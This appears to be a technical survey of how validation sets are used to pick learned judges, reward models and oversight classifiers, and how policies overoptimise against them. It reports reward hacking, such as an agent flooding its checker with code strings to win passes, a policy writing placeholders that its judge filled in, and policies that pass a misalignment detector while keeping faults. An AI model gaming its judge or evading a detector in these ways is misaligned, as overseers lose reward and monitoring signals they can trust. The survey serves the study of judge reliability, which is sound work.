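# Validation-set selection and reward-model overoptimisation in learned judges and oversight classifiers

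## Learned judges, oversight classifiers and the data used to check them

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers of large language models use judges because even a modest training run produces tens of thousands of outputs, more than people can read and grade. An oversight classifier flags harmful inputs or outputs, or signs of trouble in a model's internal computations. Both tools learn from labelled examples and make mistakes, so developers check them on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. Developers usually keep the version that performs best on this set.

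The policy is the language model that developers are training or selecting, treated as a distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A policy trained to score well with a judge shifts towards outputs the judge scores highly, including those it overrates by mistake. Overoptimisation means continuing the optimisation past the point where real quality stops rising, even though the judge's score may still climb. By then, the validation set may contain no examples of the judge's mistakes that matter most.

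### Reward models, prompted judges, guard classifiers and probes

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Its training data are usually comparisons, since people are better at picking the better of two answers than at writing a good one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If annotators preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the model gives that choice the probability

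$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

When the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the model gives that preference a probability of 0.73, and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. When it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other outputs. Developers use reward models to supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback and to filter out weak candidate answers at inference time.

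A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions to grade. It may give a score, choose between two outputs, or compare an answer with a reference when no simple rule can do so. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, describes using prompted judges, calibrated against the preferences of domain experts, as rewards for drafting and other work that has no complete programmatic test. Such a judge needs no training of its own, but it still needs checking. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, ties validation to the combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold, which implies that rewriting the prompt creates a new judge.

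Guard classifiers, which label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, began as moderation and evaluation tools, and researchers now also try them as rewards. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained policies against the open guard classifier WildGuard and against Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability of a fixed label. Their basic reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the judge's probability that a response is harmful. In some runs, they also used $p$ as a gate, sending responses on which the judge was unsure to a stronger and more expensive judge.

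An activation probe is a classifier much smaller than a language model. It reads the hidden states of the model being monitored, which are the numbers that model computes internally for each piece of text. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers for each piece and averages the sums over the whole text. A probe adds almost no computation because the monitored model computes its hidden states anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job.

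### Training, validation and test sets, and a fourth distribution

Developers fit a judge's parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose among fully or partly trained versions, and measure the chosen version on the test set. They need two held-out sets because the highest validation score among many candidates is partly due to luck and so overstates how good that candidate is. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, set its threshold on validation data as well, and only then counted errors on test prompts. *InfoMem* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long documents, also keeps the test set out of the selection by reporting the policy checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the highest validation accuracy.

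A set of examples that influenced a researcher's decision is a validation set, even if a paper calls it a test set. Papers use the two terms loosely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set aside a tenth of their 100,000 comparisons as a "test set" for computing what they call validation loss.

If all three sets come from the same source, a good test score shows only that the judge works on examples from that source. Distribution shift is any difference between the examples used to check the judge and those it is given in use. It can be severe even when no one is trying to fool the judge. The simple averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones.

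Optimisation also causes a shift, because the outputs of a policy trained against the judge form a fourth distribution. Nobody can sample from it before training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) searched 174,760 answers from an untrained policy for 14 families of empty or degenerate answers of the sort that fool judges, such as a lone bracket, and found 19. A validation set of a thousand answers from that policy would most likely contain none, so a judge that accepted every such degenerate answer could still score perfectly on it.

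*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained against the benchmark's own checker learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the language model inside the checker and won undeserved passes. The developers saw the exploit only once they ran reinforcement learning, and they stopped it by adding a style check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that almost every published error rate for such checkers comes from a fixed set of outputs. One checker in the survey, which worked without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but the rate fell to 17% as the model producing the answers grew stronger.

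### Counting errors

Suppose an oversight classifier gives ten outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. The four harmful ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The threshold is the score above which the classifier raises a flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the harmful output at 0.3 is a miss and the harmless output at 0.7 is a false alarm. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

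| Threshold | Misses (of 4 harmful) | False alarms (of 6 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 2 |

The best stopping point depends on how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful output scores above a randomly drawn harmless one. It does not require fixing a threshold. The example has 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output. The harmful output scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

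If the same classifier serves as a judge that rewards every output scoring below 0.5, the miss at 0.3 becomes a false acceptance, a bad output that earns a reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing automatic answer checkers, divides accepted bad outputs by all bad outputs, which here gives one in four. Some papers divide by all accepted outputs instead, which gives the same judge an error rate of one in six. Error rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

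Ranking accuracy, the usual score for reward models, requires pairs of outputs for the same prompt. For example, the harmful outputs can be paired, in the order given, with harmless outputs that have harm scores of 0.4, 0.25, 0.7 and 0.2. If the reward is one minus the harm score, the harmless output gets the higher reward in three of the four pairs, so the ranking accuracy is 75%.

The term "false positive" has two meanings in this literature. Gupta and Joshi, like most work on answer checkers, use it for a wrong answer that gets a reward. Kramár and colleagues use it for a harmless request that gets flagged. In a safety judge these are opposite errors, and a change that lowers one often raises the other. "False acceptance" and "false alarm" are clearer terms. The two also need separate counts, because a judge's errors can all be of one kind. On one human-labelled test set, Lee and colleagues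 found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. False acceptance is the worse error when the judge is used as a reward.

### Putting pressure on a judge

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a judge. The policy generates n outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged.

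Policy-gradient training does change them, by making well-rewarded outputs more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each sampled output's reward with the prediction of a second network, the value network, and raises or lowers the output's probability accordingly. Its clipped objective removes any gain from changing a probability by more than a set ratio in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses no value network. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives output $i$ the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, computed over the group's rewards. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, so a group with identical rewards produces no update. The calculation treats deserved rewards and false acceptances the same way, and Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies both.

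KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 for ten samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand, so each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples as the last. In reinforcement learning, developers often maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. This penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the judge was trained to score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation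 otherwise pushes the policy into regions that were thinly represented in the judge's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. A small divergence does not guarantee safety, because, as Gao and colleagues note, a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

The proxy reward is the score being optimised, and the gold reward is the score that represents what people want. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to provide the gold reward and fitted scaling laws to how its score rises and then falls as a policy optimises a smaller proxy reward model.

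### Goodhart's law in four kinds

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, which Gao and colleagues later applied to reward models.

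Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, selecting the output with the highest proxy score also tends to select a large error. When both parts follow normal distributions, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain times $\text{Var}(\text{gold})/(\text{Var}(\text{gold})+\text{Var}(\text{error}))$. With equal variances, an output that scores two points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward one point above average. This is fairly harmless, because a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward.

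Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the earlier relation between the proxy and true quality no longer holds. For example, longer answers may really be better among ordinary answers, and a reward model may learn to score them higher. Beyond some length, the benefit ends but the reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to explain most of the eventual fall in gold reward, which simple noise cannot produce.

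In causal Goodhart, the measured feature correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative, even at ordinary lengths.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent influences the measure in pursuit of its own goals. Gao and colleagues did not analyse it because their GPT-3 policies were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their scaling laws might fail for stronger policies. Manheim and Garrabrant also include in this category the "cobra effect", in which the incentive itself gives the agent a reason to game the measure. It is named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. Training a policy on a judge's score is similar because it rewards the policy for gaming the judge.

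Real failures do not always fit a single category. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to propose research ideas, using a prompted judge that compared each proposal with the abstract of a published paper. The policy began to write placeholders instead of ideas. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract in its own reasoning, found a good match and gave the reward. This failure could be called extremal or adversarial, depending on how much intent one attributes to the policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that the taxonomy separates cases without fully formalising them. The taxonomy is still useful for judging a validation set, because held-out examples of ordinary outputs allow an estimate of ordinary noise but carry little information about a region the policy has yet to reach.

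### Where optimisation acts

Developers can optimise against a validation set while they are still choosing the judge. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies for their judge and measured their refinements on a fixed set of 177 examples, labelled by seven experts. Precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, rose from 0.85 for a single prompted model to 1.00 for a panel of models that debate. A strength of the set is that its examples came from several training runs, so it included outputs from policies already under optimisation. But the panel's design was refined on those same 177 examples, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than the same score on fresh examples would be.

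Once the judge is fixed, best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimises the policy against it by searching through outputs. This search can make far more attempts than a developer comparing prompts. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, each run scored 76,800 outputs. The search does not use the validation set, so the judge's validation score stays the same even as the outputs that the set was meant to represent become rarer.

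Developers can also use a judge or a misalignment detector only after training, to decide which policy to keep. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this differs from training against the detector. Gradient descent can turn a policy that fails the test into a nearby one that passes but keeps its faults, whereas rejecting a finished policy and training another by a different method does not push any policy towards passing. The distinction is clearest when each new attempt ignores the results of the previous one. In practice, developers look at which attempts scored well and try more of the same, so the detector's errors begin to shape the policies.

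## What happens when the best-scoring judge is picked on a validation set

A judge's validation score differs from its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole distribution the examples came from, because the validation set is only a sample of that distribution. For a single judge, the score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But the top scorer among many judges tends to be one whose score is too high, even if every label is correct.

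For a judge with true accuracy $p$ and a validation set of $n$ examples, the typical size of the error is the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If $k$ judges share the same true accuracy and their errors are independent, the winner's expected score exceeds that accuracy by about

$$m_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected largest value among $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500.

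Salimi and colleagues compared judge prompts on 177 labelled items. If fifty of those prompts all had a true accuracy of 0.85, the standard error of each measured accuracy would be 0.027 and the winner would score about 0.91, 6 points above its true accuracy. The table gives the expected overstatement, in percentage points, for other numbers of candidates and examples at the same true accuracy.

| Candidates | 177 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
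|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Judges' errors are correlated, because the judges all grade the same items and most of them get the hard ones wrong. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two judges' correctness on an item, the overstatement is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity among 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, fifty judge prompts would overstate the winner by about 4 points instead of 6, and prompts that differ by a few words may well be more alike than that. Repeated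 runs do not have the same effect. Salimi and colleagues averaged five runs of each configuration, which reduces the randomness in the judge's own sampling but not the randomness from the choice of the 177 items.

If all the candidate prompts are equally good, picking the top scorer does no harm beyond the inflated score. If they differ, picking the top scorer helps, but by less than the scores suggest. Suppose that true accuracies vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the same as that of the noise in the validation scores. The top scorer of fifty prompts would then score about 8.5 points above the average prompt but be only about 4.3 points more accurate. This is regressional Goodhart, and it happens when the judge is chosen, before any policy is involved. Scoring the chosen judge on a separate test set removes the bias, although with 177 examples the 95% margin of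 error is still about 5 points either way.

### A guarantee that covers every candidate

The normal approximation describes what to expect. A guarantee needs an inequality that holds for any true accuracy and any correlation between judges. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The union bound then adds up this probability over all $k$ candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the result as

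$$\Pr\{\text{some candidate's score is off by more than } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2k/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 50 candidates, 177 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.147. So if the selected judge scores 0.91, we can only say with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is at least 0.76. Most of that margin comes from the small validation set, since even a single judge would have a margin of 0.10. In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) rearrange the same formula to calculate how many examples a developer needs. For 50 candidates, a margin of 0.05 requires about 1,500 examples and a margin of 0.03 about 4,200.

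Salimi and colleagues' results depend on counts smaller than 177. Their final panel reached perfect precision but accepted only 30% of the good ideas, and its accuracy was 0.78, below the 0.82 of their first judge. They made this trade deliberately, to keep false acceptances out of training. The published rates imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward and that the panel accepted about 17 of them. The first judge accepted about 27 good ideas and 5 bad ones. Precision therefore rose from 0.85 to 1.00 because the panel rejected about five bad ideas that the first judge had accepted.

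Even without selection, a judge whose 17 acceptances were all correct could have a true precision as low as 0.84, at 95% confidence. The false acceptance rate is better constrained, because accepting none of roughly 121 bad ideas puts it below about 2.5%. But the search over designs makes both bounds less reliable. Panels with two, four and six debating models all reached a precision of 1.00, while a panel with three reached 0.96, a difference of about one accepted bad idea.

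### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

The union bound holds if the developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, a developer reads the scores, keeps what worked and writes the next prompt based on them. Prompt 51 then depends on the validation items through the first fifty scores, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. The union bound would also have to cover far more candidates. Each score on $n$ items can take $n+1$ values, so, as Mania and colleagues point out, a developer following a fixed strategy for $k$ rounds could arrive at any of $(n+1)^{k-1}$ final candidates.

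Blum and Hardt describe an attack that inflates a validation score without any skill at the task. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On 177 items, the best of 500 random lists would score about 61%. The majority vote would score about 83%, though its true accuracy would still be 50%. With $k$ lists and $n$ items, the gap between the validation score and true accuracy grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ under this attack, compared with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ candidates fixed in advance.

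Ordinary model building can inflate a classifier's score on held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes, all of them random noise. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, though no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A developer follows much the same procedure by keeping the judge prompts that did well on a validation set, letting them vote and reporting the vote's score on the same set.

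### Limiting what the scores reveal

The safest remedy is to label a fresh set for every candidate, but this is expensive. The formula in Hubis and colleagues gives a total of about 76,000 examples for 50 successive candidates with a margin of 5 points.

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse one held-out set many times. The analyst can see the training set but can query the held-out set only through the algorithm. A query is any quantity between 0 and 1 that can be averaged over examples, such as whether a judge is correct. Before starting, the analyst sets a tolerance $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The algorithm then works as follows:

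1. It adds random noise to $T$ to get a working threshold. All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.
2. For each query, it computes the average on the training set and the average on the held-out set, and compares the gap between them with the working threshold plus fresh noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
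4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average plus noise, subtracts one from the budget and draws a new working threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, so replacing any one held-out example hardly changes the probability of any sequence of answers. A candidate built from those answers therefore cannot closely fit the peculiarities of individual examples. By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\beta$, all answers to $m$ queries are within $\tau$ of the truth until $B$ queries have overfitted the training set by more than $\tau/2$. The number of held-out examples required grows only with the logarithm of $m$, but it grows with $B$ at a rate between $\sqrt{B}$ and $B$. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about 4 points of the true 50%.

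The constants in the proof are a serious obstacle for small validation sets. For 50 queries, a margin of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, they require about five million held-out examples. Labelling a fresh set for each query would take fewer examples up to about 3,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use and ran their simulation with looser settings, which prevented overfitting there but are not covered by the proof. A prompted judge also has no training set to compare with the held-out set, although a second labelled set can take its place. The theorem assumes that the held-out examples come from the distribution of interest, so it offers no protection against the shift that optimising a policy causes.

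The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, gives the developer less information in exchange for a simpler rule. If a new candidate beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best, and the developer learns only that the candidate was not clearly better. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a step of 0.05 allows only about twenty improvements, which keeps the number of possible histories small enough for a union bound. With $k$ candidates and $n$ items, the worst-case error grows like $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. For 50 candidates and 177 items, this is 0.37 before any constant factor, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful at that size.

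Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically. It compares the new candidate with the current best candidate on each item, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. If two judges differ in correctness on 26 of 177 items, the new judge must be correct on at least 16 of those 26. Developers could easily adopt this rule, but its threshold is a heuristic and many candidates would still pass by luck.

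The Ladder's published score stayed within the range expected from chance under the random-answer attack with 4,000 labels, while the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. But the Ladder assumes one stream of candidates per person. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several engineers tuning judges on the same set and sharing their notes would create a similar problem.

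### Why heavy reuse often does little harm

In 2014, researchers thought that overfitting to reused test sets was common. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, where the gap between scores on the reused public test set and the final private one often revealed it. Larger studies in 2019 found much less. Recht and colleagues followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and re-evaluated published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models held. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the drop to small differences between the old and new images. Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred Kaggle competitions and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021),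 found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some apply to judges better than others. Similarity between candidates probably applies, since developers tend to try variations on one prompt or one base model. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder by hand, which would apply to a disciplined developer. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers another explanation, that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many possible labels. This does not carry over to a pass-or-fail judge, which has only two labels, compared with ImageNet's thousand.

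The biggest difference between ImageNet and a judge's validation set is size. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error for a typical model is about 0.2 points, compared with 2.7 for a judge scored on 177 items. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even without accounting for similarity between models, about 257,000 models fixed in advance could be tested on ImageNet with every score within one point of the model's true accuracy. The published models also differed widely in accuracy, so their ranking was easy to preserve. Two judge prompts may differ by only two points, which is three or four items out of 177.

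Fregonara and colleagues ran experiments closer to the case of a small judge set, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations, chose one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. On the image tasks, the winners tied in 41–48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same model. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task with only 4,076 examples across the training, validation and test sets, they tied in 13%.

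On 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in the main results, the average advantage from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The four exceptions were all on MRPC, the only binary language task among the three benchmarks in those results. The search was random, so no configuration depended on earlier scores, and the results provide little evidence about a developer who rewrites prompts after reading the errors.

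Tuning can also end on a configuration that does worse on new data than one the search had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no sign of this in about 60% of tuning runs. Overall, the evidence suggests that a developer can often trust a large reused validation set to rank clearly different candidates. It gives much less support for trusting the winner's exact score on a small set, and that score matters when the developer uses the judge's error rate to decide whether it is safe to use as a reward.

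### Picking a checkpoint

Developers also choose among the checkpoints of a single training run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the gain from this choice when a language model learns from example answers. Their main collection has 1,038 checkpoints from 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. Within a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points of accuracy, which seems large enough for a good choice to matter.

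To see how much of that gain was real, they split the test items in half at random, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits of each run. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

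In 60 runs on mathematical problems, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test items by only 0.32 points. Choosing by validation accuracy beat choosing by validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the reference answers, by 0.71 points. But its advantage over keeping the last checkpoint was only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The researchers then did 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with the protocol fixed before training. Checkpoints chosen with 1,024 validation questions scored 0.09 points higher than the last checkpoint, and the interval again included zero.

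The models in this study write answers rather than judge them, and a judge that overfits its training comparisons late in a run could gain more from an earlier checkpoint. The intervals also do not rule out small real gains. Still, the split-half test takes little compute and works for any set of candidates, including reward-model checkpoints or the hundred probe seeds that Kramár and colleagues compared. The last checkpoint is a useful baseline because choosing it uses no validation data. Validation accuracy beat a poor selection rule here, but that does not show that selection was worth doing.

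### When the validation set is a public benchmark

Many developers choose a reward model from a public leaderboard, such as the widely used RewardBench, and so share a validation set. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and leading reward models rank more than 95% of the pairs correctly. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten of the top models keep this accuracy when the items are changed in ways that should not affect the ranking. Its 28 transformations include paraphrasing, adding typing errors, surrounding the text with quotation marks and renaming variables in code.

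The clearest failure came from a formatting accident in the benchmark's mathematics items. Every better response put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every worse response put it under a heading marked "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model could therefore get part of its original score by recognising the format. More validation items of the same kind would not have exposed this, because the format always matched the correct label.

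Rankings also changed, unlike in the ImageNet replication. Among the seven models that output a numerical score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. The experiments differ, however, because Recht and colleagues collected new examples by the original procedure, while some reWordBench transformations are deliberately awkward, such as encoding the prompt with a letter-shifting cipher.

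It is also hard to tell how much of the fall comes from repeated selection on RewardBench and how much from general brittleness. Wu and colleagues trained a standard reward model on HelpSteer2, a separate collection of rated conversations, and its accuracy also fell by 9 to 21 points. They then trained a second version with an added penalty that grows with the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table shows the ranking accuracy of both versions.

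| RewardBench category | Standard, original items | Standard, transformed | With penalty, original items | With penalty, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

A developer choosing by the original benchmark would take the standard model in all four categories, but the model with the penalty was better to optimise against. Wu and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 64 sampled responses, and also fine-tuned policies on the picked responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, preferred the results from the penalised model in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons. Human ratings would be stronger evidence, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases used to train the penalised model.

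## How validation examples can set the weights of training data

Developers can use a validation set during training, to decide how much each training example should count, as well as afterwards, to choose among finished judges. A developer may have 100,000 cheap comparisons, many of them mislabelled, and only a few hundred that experts have checked. The checked comparisons are too few to train a judge on, but the developer can use them to work out which of the cheap ones to trust.

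### Two nested problems

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the judge's loss on training example $i$, which for a reward model is the Bradley-Terry loss on one comparison, and let $w_i$ be that example's weight. The inner problem trains the judge on the weighted data:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

The outer problem looks for the weights that produce the judge with the lowest average loss on $M$ validation examples:

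$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell^{\text{val}}_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big).$$

Researchers call this bilevel optimisation because one minimisation sits inside the other. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, analysed the ideal case, where the weight can be any function of the example and both levels use the same loss. One best solution weights each kind of example by its frequency in the validation data divided by its frequency in the training data. If coding questions make up 10% of the training comparisons and 30% of the validation comparisons, each coding comparison gets a weight of three. The result requires every kind of validation example to occur in the training data. Reweighting therefore cannot help a judge learn about a kind of degenerate answer missing from its training data, however many the validation set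 contains.

Weights can also correct for wrong labels. Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, so that the right difference in score is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If random noise flips 30% of the labels, A wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, and unweighted training gives a difference of $\log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66$. Counting each recorded win for A 4.6 times as heavily as a win for B restores the correct difference. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) proved in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that solving an ideal outer problem with clean validation labels gives exactly this ratio.

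### A weight from each gradient

Solving the nested problems exactly would mean training a new judge after every change to the training examples' weights. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an approximation that recalculates these weights at every training step.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for training example $i$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ the average gradient over the validation examples. The method gives each example in the current batch a trial weight $\varepsilon_i$, starting from zero. A step of size $\alpha$ would move the parameters to $\theta - \alpha\sum_i \varepsilon_i g_i$, and for small weights the validation loss would become approximately

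$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \alpha \sum_i \varepsilon_i \,(g_i \cdot g_{\text{val}}).$$

Raising an example's weight therefore lowers the validation loss in proportion to the inner product $g_i \cdot g_{\text{val}}$. The method sets negative products to zero and scales the rest to sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\; g_i \cdot g_{\text{val}})}{\sum_j \max(0,\; g_j \cdot g_{\text{val}})}.$$

Clipping prevents negative weights, which would train the model to do badly on some examples and tend to make training unstable. If no product is positive, every weight is zero and the batch has no effect. Otherwise the real training step uses the new weights. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

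The table applies the formula to three training examples and a judge with only two parameters.

| Training gradient | Product with (1, 0) | Weight | Product with (0, 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| (−0.5, 0.9) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| (0.1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.11 | −1 | 0 |

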